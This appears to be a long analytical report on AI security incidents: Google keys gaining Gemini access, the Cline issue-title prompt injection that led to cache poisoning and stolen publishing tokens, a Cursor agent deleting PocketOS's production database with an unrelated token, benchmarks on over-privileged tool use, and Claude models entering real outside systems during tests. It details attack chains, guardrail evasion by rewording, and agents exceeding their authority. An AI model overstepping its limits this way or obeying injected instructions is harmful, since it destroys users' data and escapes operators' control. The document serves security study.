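Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended, which was true in the narrow sense that an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every enabled service. Truffle objected, and on 1 December it supplied examples from Google's own websites. The next day Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug and asked for the full list of keys.

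By 12 December Google had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini, and it promised to fix the underlying cause before Truffle published its study. In January it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning a credential could gain rights it should not have. Google had still not finished the fix on 2 February. Truffle's 90-day deadline passed on 19 February, and it published the study on 25 February. PPC Land pointed out that Firebase updated its checklist the next day but still told developers that keys were not secret and did not mention Gemini.

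Google then closed the route in stages. From 7 May the Gemini API blocked unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. From 28 May AI Studio issued a new type of key, the "auth key", which is tied to a service account (an identity for a program) and by default works only for Gemini. On 19 June, just under seven months after Leon's report, the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, as Google confirmed in a forum announcement. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) accepts that the change addresses the core problem.

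This time Google warned project owners beforehand, but that did not always help. In the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a recipient describes checking every project in the organisation without finding an unrestricted key. According to the email, the project contained at least one, but the passage quoted in the thread does not identify the key.

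Google had also planned for the Gemini API to reject all standard keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026, but this apparently did not happen on schedule. Tech Dev Notes found the deadline still in Google's documentation on 16 September and recorded its removal on 26 September, with no new date or reason. Google's release notes (2026), which run to 13 October, contain no entry for the rejection, but this is weak evidence because they also omit the June cutoff, which did take place. Abbi Labs' guide, which summarises Google's documentation and was current on 29 November, still lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected. Compatibility may have been a problem, since Google's staff asked developers in another thread, *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, to report software that did not work with the new keys.

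The missed deadline matters less because, since June, a map key can open Gemini only if somebody has added Gemini to its list of permitted services. The September change would have caught public keys with Gemini added in this way. Abbi Labs describes one way this can happen when a coding agent is asked to add an AI feature. The agent finds the Firebase key already in the app's settings, reuses it and adds Gemini to its list. The page then exposes a working Gemini key, much as before, but the project's settings now show that Gemini was explicitly permitted.

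### Losses on the victims' word

Nobody has established how many attackers used these keys. The clearest account of a loss is a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, about a $14,000 bill at a small family tyre shop in Brazil. The poster says an attacker copied a public Maps key and used it to call Gemini. Truffle relays two more reports, one from a developer who told Truffle's online community about a $1 million bill and one from a Canadian small business owner who wrote about a $10,000 bill. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* mentions a Reddit user who alleged $82,314.44 in charges over two days, compared with the usual $180 a month.

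All four figures come from the victims' own accounts. The Reddit user described a stolen Gemini key, so that case may be ordinary theft unrelated to maps. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports Google's statement that criminals who hijack access to AI models have generated more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. Google's figure covers such theft in general, so it makes the victims' sums believable but doesn't support their explanation of the cause.

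After copying the key from the tyre shop's website, the attacker sent requests straight to Google, so limiting how often visitors could make requests to the website would not have stopped the attack. The poster also complains that Google offered no hard limit on spending. Google's release notes list spending caps for AI Studio projects from 12 March 2026, but an owner who thinks a project only displays maps has little reason to set a cap on Gemini.

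These reports are all about bills, which reach the owner even if no one is monitoring the project. Someone who used a key only to read stored documents might have added very little to the bill, so the lack of reported data theft is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Whether this was ordinary misconfiguration

Owners could have prevented the problem by restricting their keys, since a key restricted to Maps never gave access to Gemini. Google told them in its Maps documentation to restrict a key before using it in production, and it displayed a warning about unauthorised use in the console where they created keys. On this view, thousands of developers had already ignored the principle of least privilege, and Gemini only made that mistake more expensive.

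Leon answers that the key was harmless when the developer published it and gained further powers later, without notice. Leon also classifies the flaw under insecure defaults and incorrect privilege assignment, two standard categories of software weakness that place the fault in Google's product rather than in the customer's use of it.

The objection explains which keys were exposed, but it explains less well why competent people, including Google's own engineers, left them unrestricted. When they made that choice, the likely harm from an unrestricted key was some stolen map requests, and Google was telling them that the key was not a secret. Even developers who followed the advice to restrict a key could easily do so in a way that did not help. A developer can limit a key to certain services or to certain websites, but only the service limit keeps it out of Gemini. The website limit relies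 on a line in the request that names the website, which a stranger can fake.

Google changed what the Gemini API accepts instead of relying on a reminder to customers, who were not solely at fault. That was the better choice because the project owners most at risk did not know their projects had anything to do with AI.

A security review of the map page would not have protected them either. Suppose a reviewer examined the page in 2022, noted the public key, checked which services the project had enabled and correctly concluded that a thief could use the key only to obtain maps. That conclusion became false when a colleague enabled Gemini. The page had become unsafe without being edited, as Hardy's compiler had, so nothing prompted a second review, and comparing the old code with the new would have shown no difference.

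The decision to enable Gemini needed a review. The person making it would have had to find out which existing keys would gain access and where those keys were published, which is hard without an inventory kept by the owner. Google has since made this check unnecessary for Gemini, and its console no longer creates entirely unrestricted keys. But Abbi Labs warns that an old unrestricted key still works for services enabled later, so enabling another Google service that gives access to something valuable could again give new powers to keys already on public pages.

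## Cline: from an issue-sorting bot to a tampered software release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The intruder used a credential stolen from Cline, and the theft very probably began with an AI bot that Cline had set up to sort bug reports.

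The evidence of real exploitation is stronger here than for EchoLeak or Google's keys, because an outsider published software that Cline had not approved. A researcher had found the weakness and reported it to Cline almost seven weeks earlier.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public bug report or request. A service called GitHub Actions runs a project's routine jobs on temporary computers. Each job follows a script called a workflow, which starts at a set time or when an event occurs, such as a new issue. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow that had Anthropic's model Claude investigate each new issue and write a first reply. Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that this workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's instructions and allowed Claude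 to run commands.

A stranger could therefore write a title asking Claude to install some software before dealing with the issue. Software packages can include a script that runs during installation, so if Claude agreed, the stranger's code would run without Claude having read it. Khan tried this in a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude complied every time, though Khan does not give the number of attempts. Khan's title looked like a setup step for the job Claude was doing. The web-page instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested were not tailored to the model's task in this way, and models rarely obeyed them.

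Controlling a temporary computer gives an attacker little by itself, because GitHub soon discards the machine. However, the workflows in a repository share a cache of files, typically the outside packages a program needs, so that they don't have to download them on every run. Any workflow running on the main branch can write to this cache, even if its script never mentions caching. Cline had another workflow that built and published a test version every night using packages from the cache. An attacker who controlled the bot's computer could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would run the attacker's code.

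The nightly workflow also had access to Cline's publishing tokens, the credentials used to upload new versions of a program to a public registry, from which users install it. Cline had one token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and one each for two editor extension marketplaces. The attacker's code could read all three and send them out.

An attacker could not directly replace a cache entry, because existing entries cannot be overwritten and the bot had no permission to delete them. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a cache grows too large, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk until the legitimate entries were deleted. GitHub used to delete these entries only once every 24 hours, which Khan says made such attacks much harder. On 20 November 2025 it began deleting them immediately, and Cline added the bot a month later. As with Google's keys,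 another company's change to its own service had increased what an integration could be used to do.

### Why the bot looked low-risk

A reviewer who checked the bot's permissions would have found them modest. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the bot could read the repository, which was already public, and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only secret it could directly access was the key billed for its use of Claude. Willison also notes that the workflow had no access to the publishing secrets, which seemed to limit the damage an injection could do. Checking for the lethal trifecta would not have raised much alarm either, because the bot had access to so little private data.

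The reviewer might still have asked why a bot that sorts issues needed to run commands. Khan recommended restricting it to reading files and making a few necessary calls to GitHub, which would have stopped the attack at the first step. The unnecessary command access was visible in the workflow's settings file, which anyone could read. The shared cache was not in that file, though, so a reviewer who did not already know how GitHub's caches work could have thought the command access was sloppy but harmless on a disposable machine.

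A separate review of the release process would probably have started with the production releases, the versions intended for all users. These also looked safe, because their workflow did not use the cache and a maintainer had to approve each release. The nightly workflow did use the cache, but it produced only test versions, so a fault there would have seemed less serious.

That reasoning is wrong about the tokens. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and the same publisher issued both the nightly and production versions of Cline. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Anyone who stole the nightly tokens could therefore publish to all of Cline's users. The maintainers' approval did not protect against this, because a thief with a token can upload to the registry without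 going through Cline's workflows.

GitHub's cache was working as designed. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) observes that every weakness in the chain was already well understood, and Khan agrees. Nobody at Cline seems to have considered how the weaknesses combined. The bot could publish software because it could write files that the more privileged nightly workflow would later trust, which makes that workflow a kind of confused deputy. To find such a capability, a reviewer has to ask where an integration can write, which other programs read from there, and what credentials those programs hold.

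Ordinary use would never have revealed the answers to those questions. Real users wrote titles about crashes and missing features, and Claude had no reason to touch the cache when sorting them. Even the attacker's title included an instruction for Claude to continue sorting afterwards.

### Whether the attack followed the disclosure

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot | −11 |
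| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately | 0 |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title | 27 |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly workflow runs fail in an unusual way | 30–33 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the findings and Cline removes the bot | 39 |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender claims to hold working tokens | 40 |
| 17 February | The unauthorised version appears and Cline revokes the npm token | 47 |

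The attack began well before Khan made the flaw public, though the tampered release came eight days after Khan's post. Snyk reported two days after the release that an unknown actor had exploited the flaw on the day of the release, which makes Khan's decision to publish look like part of the cause.

Michael Bargury established this by recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes an account whose name imitated that of GitHub's automation account, with one letter changed. On 28 January the account copied Cline's repository, and twelve minutes later it opened an issue whose title contained instructions for Claude. About five minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed further test issues over the next few days.

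Khan had meanwhile been checking the public records of Cline's workflows for signs of an attack. The failed nightly runs resembled the traces left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan could not confirm that whoever altered the cache had gained access through the bot, but called the bot the most obvious path.

None of this directly proves that the account Bargury found took the token. Somebody else could have read Khan's post on 9 February and stolen it then, but they would have had about half an hour before Cline removed the bot. They would also have needed a nightly run to pick up the altered files before Cline removed the cache from its publishing workflows the same day, so the token was very probably stolen earlier.

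The attacker still seems to have learned the method from Khan, who had tested the attack in a public copy of the repository. Anyone could see the trial titles there from 2 January, and the attacker's title told Claude to install a helper program with the same invented name as one in those trials. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public "until recently". Although Khan's report to Cline was private, the public copy contained a working demonstration. Testing in a private copy would have been safer, but it might only have delayed an attack, since another security company, Aikido, had already published a description of the same misconfiguration.

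### A report that nobody acted on

Khan found the weakness in late December, so it went undiscovered for eleven days at most. It remained in place for 39 days after Khan first reported it, on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting channel and Cline's security email address. Khan wrote to a Cline developer a week later and sent a direct message to the chief executive on 18 January. Khan made a last attempt on 7 February and received a ticket number.

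When Khan went public, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. If it had done so within 26 days of the report, no bot would have read the issue title that arrived on 28 January. More testing would not have helped Cline, because a tester had already found the problem and explained how to fix it. Many companies have a backlog of unfixed reports, but it is rarely this easy to date the harm caused by leaving one unfixed.

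Bargury writes that Cline knew about the vulnerability from 1 January. Cline had received a report by then, but the published accounts do not show whether anyone able to remove the bot had read it. In a message that Khan reproduces, Cline called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to handle reports from both channels promptly in future. If the report went unread, the people running the bot knew no more about its capability than Microsoft knew about EchoLeak before hearing from Aim, though they could have learned of it by reading the report.

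### The token that stayed active

On 9 February Cline also began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the stolen one active. To check its work, Cline looked at npm's token management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not display the type of token that had been stolen.

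The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked (OpenVSX is one of the two marketplaces). Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token and audited all releases since the bot's introduction. The audit matched all 41 npm versions from that period to Cline's source code. This was good evidence that nobody had yet published a false version, but somebody could still have been holding a token to use later.

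Cline first failed by leaving a report unanswered. This time it acted, but was wrong about which credentials still worked. It relied on a list when it could have tried logging in to npm with the old token, much as Truffle Security had tested Google's keys. After the attack, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully instead of treating the replacement as complete.

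### What the tampered version did

The intruder added only one instruction to the new version. When a user installed Cline, that instruction also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Cline's own program was identical to the previous release. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the editor extensions were unaffected.

Likhith works for StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious releases. Its system flagged the new version after 14 minutes, partly because somebody had uploaded it from an ordinary user account, while earlier releases came from an automated process that recorded their origin. Cline published a clean version almost eight hours after the tampered one appeared. The figure of 4,000 is for downloads, which can include automated copying and repeated installations, so fewer people may have been affected.

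Observers disagreed about how serious this was. Cline stressed that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also described the overall impact as low. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it has broad access to the machine and is designed to keep running in the background. Bargury was suspicious of Cline's "low" severity rating in an early note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, and later wrote that the severity was as high as possible.

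The low rating reasonably describes the known damage but understates what the bot had made possible, because the same extra instruction could have installed anything. The attacker may also have held the marketplace tokens for several days before 9 February. Cline had recently announced five million installations of its extension, and many editors update extensions automatically. Users avoided worse harm mainly because the attacker chose not to cause it.

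Bargury suspects a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward, because the same account had just been probing a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The software the attacker chose to install was harmless, which fits this theory. But a bug hunter could have proved the flaw existed by showing Cline the token, without putting an agent on strangers' computers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still lists the culprit as an unknown actor.

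### What Cline changed

Cline removed the bots that reviewed issues and proposed code changes, and took the shared cache out of the workflows that handle publishing tokens. Removing the cache is the more durable repair because it would protect the release process even if another workflow with command access were compromised later, though it makes builds somewhat slower. Cline also said it was designing stricter limits on privileges and secrets for any future bot. Khan had also advised publishing nightly versions under a separate name and account, so that someone who stole a token from the nightly process could not use it to publish to production users.

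Cline adopted OpenID Connect (OIDC) for publishing to npm. Under OIDC, GitHub confirms which workflow is publishing and npm accepts the release on that basis, so there is no permanent token to steal. Accounts differ on when Cline made the change. Rizwan, in *Post-mortem*, presents it as a response to the incident, while Likhith found that earlier legitimate releases already used it. If Likhith is right, Cline had a safer way to publish before the attack but had left the old one open, and the intruder used that. OIDC would not have been enough by itself, because hostile code running inside an approved workflow could still publish during that run, although it could not keep a credential and use it two weeks later.

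Five months after the Cline attack, the security company Noma reported a similar weakness in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe an automated job in plain language and have an AI agent carry it out. Its report, *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026), describes a workflow that read public issues, could also read the organisation's private repositories, and posted its replies as public comments. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied the contents of a private file into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but they got past them by rewording the request. The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own repositories and did not report any real theft. Here the workflow's configuration gave it access to the private repositories, so a reviewer could have found the danger without tracing a shared cache. The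 Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not added the warning Noma proposed for its documentation. GitHub later updated the documentation, according to Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, but Noma maintains that the underlying design flaw is still there.

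## PocketOS: a coding agent that used a credential nobody meant to give it

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company's AI coding agent deleted the live production database that its customers rely on. Nobody was trying to make the agent misbehave, unlike at Cline, where an outsider tricked a bot.

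The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on the social network X the next day. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, which replied the following Tuesday with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by one of its engineers, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but differ on how far Railway was to blame.

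### How the agent found the token

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, it encountered a credential that did not match. Without asking, it tried to clear the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which nobody had requested. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. A single request with that token deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

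When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself will write something plausible whether or not it is the real reason. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, so it did not strictly cover a request to a storage provider. The agent's actions are better established, since Abdelwahab confirms that it found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported on the aftermath.

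The agent used the credential without exploiting any software flaw. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explains that a coding agent seldom needs one because its job requires it to run commands, and any command it runs can use whatever credentials are within reach. In the paper's example, instructions hidden in a code repository lead the agent to misuse those credentials, whereas at PocketOS an error message alone led to the misuse.

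### What the token allowed

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know it could also delete storage, and writes that the company would never have kept it in a file had it known. According to Crane, every Railway token has full permissions, and customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, covering everything in the account.

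Both may be right, because they seem to be talking about different limits. Abdelwahab says Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, down to one environment of one project, so a token confined to staging could not have touched production. But Crane wanted a token that could manage domains and do nothing else, and the only finer permissions Abdelwahab mentions are for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A token for managing production domains would presumably still have been able to delete production storage. Abdelwahab also concedes that the easiest way through Railway's setup page produced a token with more access than the work needed.

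The way Railway handled deletions made the token more dangerous. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. A developer who knew Railway mainly through the website could easily have thought that all deletions were reversible. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions requested by programs.

Abdelwahab now recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's disk. According to the post, this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong for an agent that can also run commands. The agent at PocketOS bypassed such tools and sent its request straight to Railway, and a better MCP server would not have removed the old token from the file.

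### What PocketOS lost and got back

Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the backups were deleted with it. Its documentation mentioned this. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

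The service was down for less than 30 hours, although the incident is often remembered as a 30-hour outage and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, writes of 30 hours of chaos. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and by then customers were working again from the old copy. The missing data was gone for about two days, until Railway restored it on Sunday.

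Railway's chief executive told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. The company keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers that don't set up their own, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back. The agent could not destroy the data for good, so its effective capability was smaller than it first appeared. But for more than 30 hours, Railway had been unable to tell Crane that the data could be recovered.

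Before the deletion, the relevant facts were split between the two companies. Railway knew what an account-wide token could do, and PocketOS had put one in a file its agent could read. Neither company had a reason to connect these facts during ordinary use, because the token worked for domains and the agent didn't need it while its own credentials worked. Neither account of the incident gives the date PocketOS created the token, so they don't show how long the danger had existed.

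Anthropic had seen similar behavior from the model, Opus 4.6, during internal pilot use. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's report, which mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens." Crane could have read about this tendency and still not known that there was a powerful token for the agent to acquire. Crane had also written safety rules for the project and was relying on the guardrails Cursor advertised, and told Leib, "I thought we were protected."

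### Whether other agents do this

There are other cases like PocketOS. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it mistook for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR took 24 of them from public documents and believes that most of those happened in real use. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR doesn't know how many sessions went normally. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors.

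Experiments can supply the missing denominator. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the 544-scenario study that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Each scenario gives a model an everyday request and six simulated tools, three with modest privileges and three with broader ones, such as an administrator's override. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the model never needs the broader privileges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 checked this for each scenario, and human reviewers then checked it again. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.

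The model may make up to five tool calls. Each weaker tool returns a temporary error on the first call, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable, and works on the second. The stronger tools work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the model uses a stronger tool while it still has a weaker one left to try.

In one scenario, the user asks Qwen3-4B, a small model outside the main comparison, to enrol a student in a biology course. The model calls an ordinary enrolment tool and gets the temporary error. It then switches to an administrator's tool that forces the entry through without the usual checks, and reports success.

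Six of the eleven models in the main comparison had rates above 30%, including two small ones, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The paper's breakdown by type of risk implies a rate of 2.6% for Claude (14 of 544 cases). Infrastructure tasks, the kind closest to PocketOS's, produced some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Claude's rate was also highest on these tasks, at 7.1%.

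Failures had a large effect even on a careful model. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool in 53 scenarios:

| Weaker tools already tried | Scenarios in which GPT-5.2 then used a stronger tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 35 |

GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 of the 544 scenarios, or 0.9%. Because 18 scenarios had already ended in escalation, at most 526 can have reached the last row. The escalation rate after two failed tools was therefore at least 35/526, or 6.7%. If every tool had worked the first time, GPT-5.2 would have looked almost perfectly restrained.

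Yang and colleagues also tried instructing models to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating. This helped, but less so once calls began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce over-privileged tool use. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, over-privileged use rose. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has no obvious reason to avoid an over-privileged tool when the request is harmless, such as an employee's request to enrol a student.

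Training on tool choice itself worked better and brought Qwen3-8B down to 27.0%. But in both the training scenarios and the test, the weaker tools failed once and then worked, so the model may partly have learned that retrying works in this particular environment.

### Over-privilege when nothing fails

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found high rates even when no tools failed. It studied skills, which are written guides that tell an agent how to do a kind of job, what it may touch and which tools to use. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and computer files, with 20 skills and 56 to 62 tools in each area. It ranks the skills and tools on five levels, from observing to bulk or administrative control, but does not show the models the ranks. The broader tools are often easier to use. For example, a model must name the folder and the account to count messages with a narrow tool,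 while a much more powerful summary tool needs no details.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the skill task, the model reads a request and picks one of the 20 skills. In the tool task, it is given a skill with its full document and every tool in the domain, and lists the calls it would make. Li and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Task | Type of request | Failure rates across the ten models |
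|---|---|---|
| Skill (600 requests) | All | 35.5–52.7% |
| | Clear about the access needed | 3.3–16.7% |
| | Wording suggests a wider scope than needed | 75.3–87.3% |
| Tool (1,543 requests) | All | 45.2–66.6% |
| | Minimum tools are straightforward | 4.5–50.9% |
| | A broader tool needs fewer details | 75.0–97.8% |
| | Close to the limit of the assigned skill | 71.1–96.0% |

These figures count empty and unreadable answers as failures, along with over-privileged ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate on the tool task, but a third of its failures were harmless empty or unreadable answers, and its over-privilege rate of 43.8% was the lowest of the ten models.

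The tool task also defines over-privilege strictly, counting any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even if the extra tool is no more powerful than the others. A model that cautiously lists a folder before opening a file could therefore fail. In the shopping domain, no model gave exactly the expected answer more than 2.2% of the time, which raises doubts about the answer key as well as the models. Li and colleagues did check 200 requests by hand, and the two reviewers agreed on 96.5% of them. The skill task is easier to interpret, because over-privilege there means choosing a skill from a higher level than the request needs.

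None of the requests contains an attack, and Li and colleagues plausibly argue that vague wording and a preference for convenience are normal in real use. But they generated the requests from templates designed to bring out particular weaknesses, and did not measure how often real users write such requests. A different mix of requests would give a different overall rate.

The skill documents state in plain language what the agent may not do, but the models often exceeded those limits. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce permissions. Crane reached the same conclusion after the agent ignored the project's rules. The FORTIS prompts never ask for the least powerful option, so the benchmark alone does not show that models disobey such a request. Yang and colleagues did ask for it and found that the instruction helped only to a limited degree.

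### From simulated choices to deployed agents

Both experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was over-privileged in 2.6% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios and in 56.0% of the requests in the FORTIS tool task. Because these results differ so widely, neither can serve as an estimate of how often the model is over-privileged in deployment.

Monitoring of actual use gives far lower numbers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. It failed 0.8% of the time in a staged test of destructive actions on production systems, and it acted destructively in 18–25% of coding tests in which the testers had written the beginning of its response. These measures cover somewhat different behaviour, but they suggest how much the result depends on the situation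 testers put a model in.

The low and high figures can both be right. Let *q* now be the share of responses in which a model has some reason to overreach and the means to do it, and *s* the probability that it then does so. The experiments create such a situation every time, so they estimate *s*, at least for their own scenarios. Monitoring estimates *q* × *s*. If one response in 500 involved such a situation and the model overreached in 5% of them, the overall rate would be 0.01%, which is still 100 cases in every million responses.

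The simulated rates could be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a few interchangeable tools and five turns do not capture the complexity of real deployments. Their models had no user to consult, and a stronger tool was always available, which probably raises the rates. But the models could choose only from the listed tools, so neither experiment could have recorded an agent finding an unlisted credential, as PocketOS's agent did. The effect of failure is better supported than the rates, because it comes from comparing the same model before and after an error within one test.

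More realistic tests are appearing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents harmless jobs with something valuable nearby, such as deleting a temporary file that sits beside an old backup of credentials. The paper points out that the usual ability tests check only whether the agent finished the job, so an agent that also deleted the backup could still get full marks. The usual security tests miss the error too, because they rely on hostile input and these jobs have none. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) is closer to real work because it gives agents functioning databases, mail and payment services. The servers log every action and whether the agent had authority for it, and a fixed program judges the outcome from those logs.

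### Discovery by accident

An agent can uncover excess capability before any attacker or tester looks for it, as the one at PocketOS did. In ordinary use, agents run into failed tasks more often than hidden instructions, which are rare. Passwords expire, services go down and settings fall out of sync, and each time an agent may look for another way to finish. During Anthropic's security tests, Claude models similarly went into real systems while pursuing their assigned tasks.

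Accidents like this will reveal only some capabilities. An agent trying to get around an error may well try a stray token or an administrator's tool. It is much less likely to discover that Copilot could send a confidential file out through an image, or that Cline's bot could alter a shared cache, because neither would help it finish the user's task.

Owners also notice only the accidents that do visible damage. If PocketOS's agent had used the token to read a setting and then completed its task, Crane might never have learned what the token could do. The enrolment scenario ends this way, with a satisfied user and skipped checks. The incidents that become public are therefore probably more destructive than most.

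An owner can look for such capabilities with less effort by making a task fail on purpose, for instance by expiring a credential in a copy of the environment and watching what the agent tries next. The copy would need to reproduce the clutter of the original, with harmless stand-ins for any real credentials, because a tidy test environment at PocketOS would not have contained the token that the agent used.

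## Anthropic's security tests: an internet connection nobody knew was open

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests that were meant to have no internet connection. Anthropic runs such tests before releasing a model, to learn how well it can attack computers and what safeguards it needs. Anthropic's partner Irregular, a security company, had built the tests that went wrong. Each was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

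No customer used this environment. The models were instructed to attack something and ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its released products, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what an office assistant would do. The case is relevant here because the connection stayed hidden for so long. The test environment was an AI integration with a capability that both its owners believed it lacked. At PocketOS, Crane knew about the token but not how much it could do. Anthropic and Irregular did not know the connection existed, although Anthropic makes the model, Irregular specialises in security, and transcripts of the runs were available to search.

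### What happened outside the exercises

| Model | Date | Runs | Effect on outsiders | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's details | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 4 | Took user records from a company and deleted an account | 24 July |
| Internal research model | June | 1 | Entered one unrelated company's system | 24 July |
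| Claude Mythos 5 | 18 July | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | 24 July |

Anthropic has published only some of these dates. In *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026) dates the malicious package from the public records of PyPI, the main registry for Python software. June 2026 appears as the current date in the research model's reasoning. That leaves April, the earliest month Anthropic gave in July, for Opus 4.7.

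In three of the four incidents, the model looked beyond its intended target after failing to reach or break into it. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the right target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to end the task seven more times. Anthropic had thought the model had a way to stop, the opposite of its mistake about internet access.

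A failed task also set off the deletion at PocketOS. In these tests, most runs gave no sign of the open connection, partly because a model that is making progress inside the exercise has little reason to look outside it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a run.

Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and focuses on the company with the matching name. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it found in July, and another for the fourth. The coincidence of names explains why Opus 4.7 targeted that company, but not why the connection was open in several exercises.

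### How a false statement hid the connection

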